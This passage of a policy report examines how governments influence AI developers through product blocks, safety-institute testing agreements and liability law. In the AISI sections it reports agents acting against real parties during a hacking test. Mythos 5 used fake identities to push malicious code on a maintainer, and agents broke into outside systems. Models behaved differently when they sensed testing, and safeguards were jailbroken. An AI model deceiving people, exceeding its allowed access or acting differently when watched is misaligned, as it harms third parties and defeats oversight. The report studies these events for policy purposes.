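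Ofcom also found a gap in its powers. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. It plainly covers X but mostly doesn't cover the separate Grok app, because a user there talks only to the chatbot. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app, although the same company's model was making them.

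| Case | Legal basis | Time to a change | What changed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | GDPR | 2 days to leave, 29 to return with changes | Notices, opt-outs, age question | Mostly across Europe |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | 54 days to stop sending prompts, 72 to return | Data transfers, privacy policy, opt-out | South Korea |
| Grok, Indonesia | Communications ministry's order | 22 days to return | Written guarantees | Indonesia |
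| Grok, Malaysia | Communications regulator's order | About 12 days to return | Unspecified safeguards | Unclear |
| Grok, UK | Online Safety Act | 10 days from first contact | Limits on undressing real people | Where the images are illegal |
| Grok, EU | Digital Services Act | None clearly due to the investigation | None clearly due to the investigation | – |

### Why the changes were fast and shallow

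A company facing a fine benefits from delay because it can keep selling while it contests the fine, whereas a blocked company loses customers every day until it satisfies the regulator. OpenAI contacted the Garante four days after the blocking order and within about a week had asked it to lift the ban, but it fought the later fine for more than a year and won.

The changes also took little work. OpenAI had to write notices and build some forms, and X had to filter requests to an image tool. Neither had to train a new model. Anyone with a phone could check roughly whether the fixes worked.

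None of the cases is known to have changed how a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, protects its weights or decides when to release it. On the six-level scale, most changes were to published documents and product safeguards. Italy's case came closest to changing training, the deepest level, because users could now keep their chats out of future training data. But the Garante did not make OpenAI retrain or withdraw the model it had already built on people's data.

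This is mostly because of the laws themselves. The GDPR protects personal data, and the Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal or harmful content. A privacy authority that suspended a chatbot for giving useful advice on growing viruses would probably lose in court. These laws also work best when there is an identifiable victim. Grok's images were public, but if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator may have nothing to show a judge until somebody uses that ability.

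Two British inquiries could still go further. Ofcom (2026) explained when it opened its case that X had a duty to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. If Ofcom finds that X failed to do this when it gave Grok its image tools, X would have to take that duty more seriously before its next launch. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is examining how xAI developed Grok as well as how it deployed it. Officials who want to influence release decisions could copy the duty to reassess risks and apply it to chatbots and agents as well as social networks.

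### From an incident to a standing rule

The EU responded to the Grok affair with a general ban. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it (text quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

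The EU ban on AI nudification apps also covers general image tools. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers must have adequate safeguards against this use, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. Regulators therefore no longer have to wait for a scandal and then negotiate.

The EU ban came less than eleven months after Indonesia's block, which is quick for EU law. Parliament already had a bill to amend the AI Act, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member in charge of the bill, with leading the effort to add the ban. An official elsewhere could draft a clause in advance, for example on reporting break-ins by AI agents, and wait for a suitable bill and incident.

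The penalties are a little lopsided because legislators found it easier to agree on a harm that people had already seen. The 7% maximum is more than twice the 3% that applies when a developer fails to assess whether its most capable model could help someone make a weapon.

It is also unclear whether Europe needed a new rule. Vergnolle asks whether it needed more regulation or better enforcement of the Digital Services Act, whose rules on systemic risk she thinks should have helped prevent the scandal. The Commission's case under that law was in its eleventh month when the ban took effect. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues raise a different problem in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They write that most of the harm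 is on small sites that are often offshore. The ban should make large developers more careful, but a fine based on turnover will not deter a site run by two people in an unknown country. Shultz and colleagues therefore want duties for the app stores, payment companies and hosts that such sites depend on.

### Where blocking fails

A country-level block usually works by checking where a user's internet connection appears to be. A virtual private network (VPN) sends the connection through another country, so a user in Jakarta can appear to be in Singapore. How much this weakens a block depends on who is harmed. Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT mainly put their own data at risk. Grok's victims were usually people other than the user, and a block in Malaysia could not stop someone in another country from using Grok to undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph. A block would be even less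 useful against AI agents that break into computers, because neither the agent nor the person running it has to be in the country it attacks.

Governments have a harder time withdrawing a model once its weights are published. South Korea's pause could not reach the copies of DeepSeek's R1 model that people had already downloaded, and a withdrawal order under the AI Act would have the same limit. For privacy this was tolerable, even helpful, since a prompt typed into a private copy never reaches DeepSeek. For dangerous capabilities it is much worse, because the owner of a copy can remove its safeguards and the developer's later fixes won't reach it. To prevent this, an order would have to come before the weights are published. After that, a government can act only against the companies that host the model or sell services built on it. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's new ban to cover the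 misuse of open-weight models too.

Even a successful block may produce only a local fix. X promised to stop Grok undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). By the regional-differences check, that limit is strong evidence that national laws influenced the company, but it also left people elsewhere without the same protection. The promise was unclear even in the UK, where sharing such an image of an adult was illegal in mid-January but creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February. Ofcom did not object to a local fix, since the Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

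A block can also hurt the country more than the company. Under the exit-cost calculation used earlier, Anthropic would lose about $13m in profit from a month's block in a country that provides 1% of its revenue. Businesses there that had built their software on Claude, Anthropic's model, could lose much more. Blocking also affects freedom of expression, and for that reason Ofcom, which would need a court order to have X blocked, has said it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, blocked first and negotiated afterwards.

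A narrower order is easier to sustain. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but left the rest of X alone. A regulator could be more selective still and suspend only the image tool, or only an agent's ability to act on outside websites. It could then restore the function once its own testers had tried and failed to reproduce the fault. Such a test might have caught the images that Reuters could still get from Grok.

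A regulator that needs a worldwide fix would usually have to negotiate for it as part of the terms for letting the product return, because its legal powers often apply only in its own territory. OpenAI's changes in 2023 went further than the Garante had demanded, but they were cheap. A worldwide change to how a company contains its agents would be more expensive.

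## Testing agreements with safety institutes

A safety institute can examine a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and can look for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. A regulator that suspends a product, by contrast, has usually seen only what the product's users have seen. In most countries, though, an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

The main example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make developers give it access and relies on their goodwill. It also notes that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have created similar bodies, often with British help.

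### How an institute gets access

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, and it has made its arrangements with one partner at a time. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, and later that year the two institutes evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft, covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards, in May 2026.

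"Access" can mean several things, and an official should find out which one a developer is offering:

| Access | What the institute can find out | Who has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether safeguards stop an ordinary user | Nobody | Any chatbot on sale |
| Downloadable weights | What the model can do once someone strips out its safeguards | Nobody | China's Kimi K3, July 2026 |
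| A pre-release model | Whether there is a problem while the developer can still delay | The developer | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its September 2026 launch |
| A model with its misuse filters off | What it could do for someone who got past the filters | The developer | Anthropic's Mythos 5, July 2026 |
| Internal information | How well a company watches its own AI systems | The developer | AISI's attempts to defeat companies' internal monitors |

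A government without an agreement can still do useful work with the first two. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute in a small country could therefore download an open-weight model and see roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago. It would learn this too late to affect the release of either model, because both would already be out.

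### Staff and computing

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about six months after it started. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

Even with many tests and many models, a full testing programme would probably spend less on computing than on the salaries of the people who design the tests and read the results. In its largest hacking tests, AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts by one model at one such test would cost up to $10,000.

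Limiting tokens to save money is also risky. AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised the token limit, and the strongest model was still improving at 100 million tokens. An institute that stopped at 10 million would underestimate what a patient attacker could do with that model.

New institutes don't have to build all their own tools. AISI published its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 and released more of its engineering tools in June 2026.

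### The assessment of Mythos in April 2026

AISI published the first independent assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in the same month Anthropic announced the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise.

The first was a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

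The second was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

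AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. With three successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result still shows that Mythos could do this, which no earlier model had managed.

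The findings also went out of date quickly. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company network test in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the latest models substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

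### What developers did with the findings

When an institute reports that its findings had "impact," it may mean that the developer fixed a safeguard and released the model on schedule, or that the developer held back the release, which is a deeper change.

AISI regularly works with developers to fix their safeguards. In September 2025, it described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that two years of AISI's results showed safeguards getting better, though every system tested could still be bypassed.

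AISI's findings likely contributed to the improvement. But the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many were fixed, and the companies run their own tests and would have fixed some flaws anyway. To claim credit for a particular fix, an institute needs a dated record of the bypass working, proof that it told the developer, and a second test in which the same bypass fails.

No developer is known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI's findings. The closest thing to a public test came in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. In a House of Lords debate that month, a peer said that AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI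 had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The word "regardless" may be unfair to Anthropic, which could have narrowed the gaps before launch without closing them completely. If every system AISI has tested can be bypassed, a rule against releasing any system that can be bypassed would block every release. But AISI and Anthropic had apparently not publicly agreed on how easy a bypass would have to be to delay the launch, so outsiders could not tell whether the decision to launch was reasonable.

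The American government, which could shut the product down, had more success with a similar complaint than AISI, which could only report its findings. According to headlines in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic suspended both models after Washington warned that they could be jailbroken (tricked into bypassing their safeguards), then tightened the safeguards to end the export controls.

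A second case offers suggestive but weaker evidence. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The same day, news came out that OpenAI had shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own alignment tests, and AISI's published result concerned the earlier model. AISI and OpenAI may have found related problems, but that doesn't show that AISI caused the decision.

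AISI has most clearly affected developers at the third level, outside testing itself. Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos in April but made the EU wait until September. This difference is strong evidence that the UK got access by building AISI.

AISI has also influenced its own government. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. It also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He then proposed four principles for the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027, including checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies.

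### How other governments got access in 2026

Most governments had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model during the spring. Anthropic shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work that began with twelve partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*.

Australia used AISI's results instead, an approach that requires a government to keep up with any corrections. On 30 April ASD (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, cited the results in advice to Australian organisations, saying that the model often failed to progress in more complex environments, particularly between office and industrial systems. AISI had been more cautious about what that failure meant, and two weeks later it reported that the newer version of the model could complete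 the industrial simulation.

Australia's new AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with AISI in May to work on evaluation methods and share research findings. As AISI describes it, the agreement doesn't guarantee access to models. Australia now plans compulsory assessments of its own.

The EU waited five months for access, even though its market was bigger than the UK's. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament demanded access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman, who said the Commission would "ensure to receive" access if it needed to once the AI Office's powers began in August.

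Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing at the end of May (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*), and in June the American export restriction cut off all foreign users. The restriction ended on 30 June, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. ENISA began testing it in September (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

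OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. OpenAI had already given the agency access to an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could demand access under Article 92 of the AI Act, so that power can't have prompted the offer, though the prospect of it might have. OpenAI's offer probably helped as well, because once one developer has given a government access to its model, a rival that refuses has to explain why.

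ENISA's access is also narrower than AISI's. Anthropic allows it only for defence, so ENISA can use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in European software but may not be able to test the model's own safeguards by attacking them. It is also unclear which version of the safeguards ENISA's copy has. The Commission and its research centre are building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. It might support deeper tests if the developers agree to them or the AI Office orders them.

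### The July 2026 test

In late July, AISI ran a routine exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges in simulated networks. But according to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those attempts an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on someone being careful.

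The agents had been acting this way since 25 July. AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and Mythos 5 sometimes did so even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. But AISI had made the behaviour easier in several ways:

- It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.
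- The developers' filters against hacking were off, so that AISI could measure what the models were capable of.
- A mistake in some of the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task.
- No monitoring system was watching the runs as they happened.

Giving weaker models internet access had been a reasonable risk, but AISI says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Institutes are useful because they can test powerful models with the filters off, but this also makes a badly contained test dangerous. Private testers have had similar trouble, and ITPro has linked misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

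AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring and checks to confirm that every task can be solved as intended. It warned GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing, and said it planned an outside review by METR, a Californian evaluator.

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI also investigated the incident together, producing research that neither the institute nor the developers would easily have done alone. AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful ("Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", UK AI Security Institute, October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear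 outside a test. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI's September finding about GPT-6 Astra concerned the same kind of attack, but in simulation. Testers had learned what to look for partly from the accident with another company's model.

A government that requires developers to report break-ins should hold its own institute to the same rule. AISI disclosed this incident voluntarily and in detail, but a less confident institute, or a minister worried about bad press, might not have done so.

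### Whether criticism costs an institute its access

The main objection to testing agreements is that a developer can end them. A developer gains from a favourable report and loses from a critical one, so it has a reason to stop cooperating with a critical institute. On this view, AISI may soften its findings to keep its access to models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, published a report calling for a regulator with the power to compel access, as summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

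Defenders of the voluntary system reply that developers benefit too, because good testers find flaws the company missed and a clean result reassures customers. A company that refuses them access also has to explain why.

Events in autumn 2026 tested both arguments. On 1 September, five weeks after the July test, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Judged by timing alone, withholding the model looks like punishment for the July test.

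Other facts make that unlikely. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so AISI was excluded along with everyone else abroad. OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved in the July test, let AISI examine GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had checked them. An official explained that this was "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appears to have gone along with it, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts a second refusal by Anthropic within the month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only model that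 the other reports name.)

On 12 October, two weeks after AISI published its unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra, the UK government announced that AISI would again test models before release. Publishing the result had therefore not prevented AISI from getting access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited close work with Washington and a summit hosted by King Charles.

Voluntary access is therefore fragile, as the objection says, but in the one clear case the threat came from the host government rather than an offended developer. Expertise did help the UK get Mythos months before the EU, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. But expertise couldn't stop Washington from interrupting access, and ministers had to get it restored. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy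 that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Narayan himself said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". It is also unclear whether AISI tested Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.2, before its launch on 9 November.

The softer form of the objection is harder to test because outsiders cannot see criticisms that AISI decided not to make. In October, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. That may be sensible restraint from a technical body, or it may be a way to stay on good terms with developers.

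### Would a legal power help?

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. It also identified the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

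Reynolds worries that the developer would leave the market, the fourth option in the earlier calculation. That risk depends on how much complying with the law costs. Giving a competent institute a few weeks' access costs a developer little compared with a year's British revenue, so it would be odd to leave over that alone. The risk would be greater if the test could delay a worldwide launch, or if the US government forbade the developer to comply.

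A British testing law also wouldn't have prevented the most important refusal of the year, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from testers. Like the EU's rules, the law would probably apply only to models on sale in the country, and Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. The Commission had been able to demand access since August, but ENISA didn't get the model either. A law would be more useful for public models such as Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because developers would have to give testers access to keep selling them.

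Without a law, an official can still ask for better terms in the agreement. It should list the models it covers, including restricted ones, and set how many days before release the institute will get them. The official could reasonably start by asking for twenty working days, the period in the EU's Code. The developer should answer each serious finding in writing and let the institute test the fix. The institute should be free to publish a summary once the fix is in place, because publication can lead to disputes. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

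The agreement should also require the developer to tell the institute promptly if its home government has asked it to withhold a model. With such a requirement, British officials could have raised the matter with the US government before Mythos 5.1 was released.

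## Liability for harm caused in the country

A testing agreement depends on the consent of the developer and, as Britain found in September, of the US government. Liability requires no consent from either, so someone injured by a model can sue, and the developer has to answer the claim even if it has never dealt with the country's government. In theory, a company that expects to pay for the harm its models do should test them more carefully, but it is difficult to make a Californian company expect to pay.

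### What a claimant has to get through

The first obstacle is jurisdiction. Courts in most countries will hear a case about harm suffered locally even if the defendant has no office there. In the EU, consumers can usually sue a company in their home courts if it directs its business to their country, and the terms of service can't easily remove that right. Bystanders, such as someone whose files were deleted by another person's AI agent, never agreed to any terms of service.

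The claimant then needs a legal basis. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and was careless. Under strict liability, they must show only that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. China's rules on generative AI go further and make the provider responsible for what its model produces, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note.

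Causation is harder to prove with AI than with most products, because other people's actions usually contribute to the injury. A user wrote the prompt, another company may have built the app, and sometimes a criminal did the damage. The developer will blame all of them. The developer also holds the evidence that could settle the matter, such as test results, logs and staff warnings, on its servers.

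A claimant who wins damages can collect them from the developer's local assets, which a court can seize, including money that local customers owe the developer. A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others, so a German court's award can be enforced against a subsidiary in Dublin. Otherwise the claimant has to ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. Californian courts generally recognise foreign awards of money if the proceedings were fair and the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant, but the state's recognition statute excludes fines and penalties. If a company has no local assets, damages may therefore be easier to collect than a regulator's fine.

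### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Europeans have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, under rules that the EU updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The update, Directive 2024/2853, removes several obstacles to claims. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, therefore fall under the old rules unless a later update changes them so much that they count as new products.

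The Directive treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. Liability is strict, and a contract can't exclude it.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act already requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. The Directive defines "authorised representative" broadly enough that this representative could probably be liable for a defective model too, so it would be wise for it to ask the developer for an indemnity. A European company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable as the manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The developer of the agent's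 model can also be liable if the model was the defective part.

The rules on evidence may matter more to a frontier developer than strict liability does. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proving the case would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

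The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, unless the country has disallowed that defence. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. A safety institute that publishes a finding about a type of model behaviour therefore makes the defence harder for every developer to use.

Germany has its law ready. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and allows claims for lost data. It is unclear how many of the other 26 member states will be on time. In a country that is late, victims can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but this may not give victims a new right to see the developer's evidence.

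### A claim worked through

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian developer with no European office releases an agent that tidies files, pays bills and keeps track of medicines. Jana, a freelance translator in Cologne, subscribes. After an update, the agent misreads a prescription and tells her to take a double dose, which puts her in hospital. It also deletes two folders and sends a payment to the wrong account.

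| Loss | Amount | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment costs and lost earnings | €12,000 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €6,000 | Yes, because German law allows it |
| Recovering family photographs | €2,000 | Yes |
| Client files from her translation work | €8,000 | No, professional data |
| Payment to the wrong account | €5,000 | No, purely financial loss |

Jana can sue the developer and its European representative together in Germany. Her prescription, her hospital record and the agent's instruction make her claim plausible to the court, so she asks for the tests the developer ran before the update and any complaints from other users. She has proved a defect if the tests show the same mistake, and the court presumes one if the developer refuses to hand them over. Because a wrong dose typically causes an overdose like hers, the court also presumes that the defect caused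 it.

The developer argues that her pharmacist's note was ambiguous. That wouldn't reduce what it owes her, because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't count against the victim. Her own carelessness could reduce it, for instance if she ignored a clear warning on the packet. If her claim under the Directive fully succeeds, she gets €20,000 of her €33,000 in losses. She might recover some of the rest under her contract or ordinary German law, but without the Directive's rules that make a claim easier to prove.

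The Directive has much wider gaps for the kind of harm that has worried governments this year. Only individuals can claim, or those who take over an individual's claim, such as a health insurer that has paid for their treatment. A company, hospital or ministry can't claim for damage to its own systems, so Hugging Face would have had no claim after OpenAI's agent broke into its systems in July. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, so someone harmed by an unreleased model that escaped from a test would probably lose. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage on their own.

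A second law, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help with some of this. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to cover claims based on a company's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused what the system did. It could have helped victims whose losses the product rules exclude, if national law already gave them a claim.

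The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the withdrawal itself to October of that year. The announcement came the same week that the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules in Paris, and critics suspected American pressure. Virkkunen denied this and said the EU was cutting bureaucracy. American pressure and the wish to cut bureaucracy may both have played a part, but the proposal had made little progress in two and a half years, which supports the Commission's stated reason.

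### Cases outside the United States

Courts outside the United States have so far dealt mainly with models' outputs and training data. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false statement about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. Two months later a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. Neither court had to consider whether the company had tested its model properly.

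The threat of a defamation suit in Australia probably led OpenAI to install a filter for one man's name. In 2023 Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, threatened to sue the company because ChatGPT had wrongly described him as a convicted criminal, when he had exposed the crime. He later dropped the matter before it reached court. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to produce his name. The filter was a limited product safeguard and did not make the model more truthful.

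The most serious litigation concerns the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had reportedly banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for violent content months earlier but had not told the police. In July, the province announced that it had hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). Around the start of September, 30 new plaintiffs brought the number of claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

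British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits were filed because OpenAI walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By 18 September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking an American court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the province's own suit against OpenAI in California (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026).

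British Columbia is thus a foreign government suing in the courts of the developer's home country, so it avoids having to enforce a judgment abroad. American procedure also gives claimants wide access to a company's internal documents, and damages can be much higher, since Canada's Supreme Court limits awards for pain and suffering to a sum now worth a little over C$450,000. However, American judges decide the case, probably under rules that British Columbia had no part in writing. *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) quotes Sharma as saying that the case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards".

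The claimants' hardest task may be to establish that the company had a duty to protect the victims. People generally have no legal obligation to protect strangers from a third person's crime. California's best-known exception comes from the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, in which the state's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A claimant could argue that a company that reads a user's violent messages and bans the account knows about as much as the therapist did. OpenAI could answer that it does not have a therapist's relationship with its users, and that under such a duty a company with hundreds of millions of users would report many people who were writing fiction or venting.

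Canadian ministers also reportedly summoned OpenAI soon after the shooting, and the company reportedly agreed to alert the police in more cases. These reports are less reliable than the court filings. If they are right, political pressure achieved in weeks what the plaintiffs were still seeking in September, and the lawsuits did not prompt OpenAI's promise, because it came first. To tell whether the practice changed, Canadian officials need to get the new threshold in writing and ask how many accounts OpenAI has since referred to the police.

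### Why computer-crime law fits agents badly

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data (section 478.1) and unauthorised modification of data (section 477.2). Prosecutors would have known to consider these offences if a person had entered the portal, but they have to prove a guilty state of mind, including intent. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore says this could be difficult if the model acted outside its instructions, and that much of the evidence would be overseas.

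The lawyer Blaine Hattie calls agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). An agent isn't a legal person and can't legally have intent, so the prosecutor has to show that the company or someone who works there had it. The people who started the test may have wanted the agent to solve a puzzle on a closed network. They didn't mean for it to enter a government website and didn't know it was doing so.

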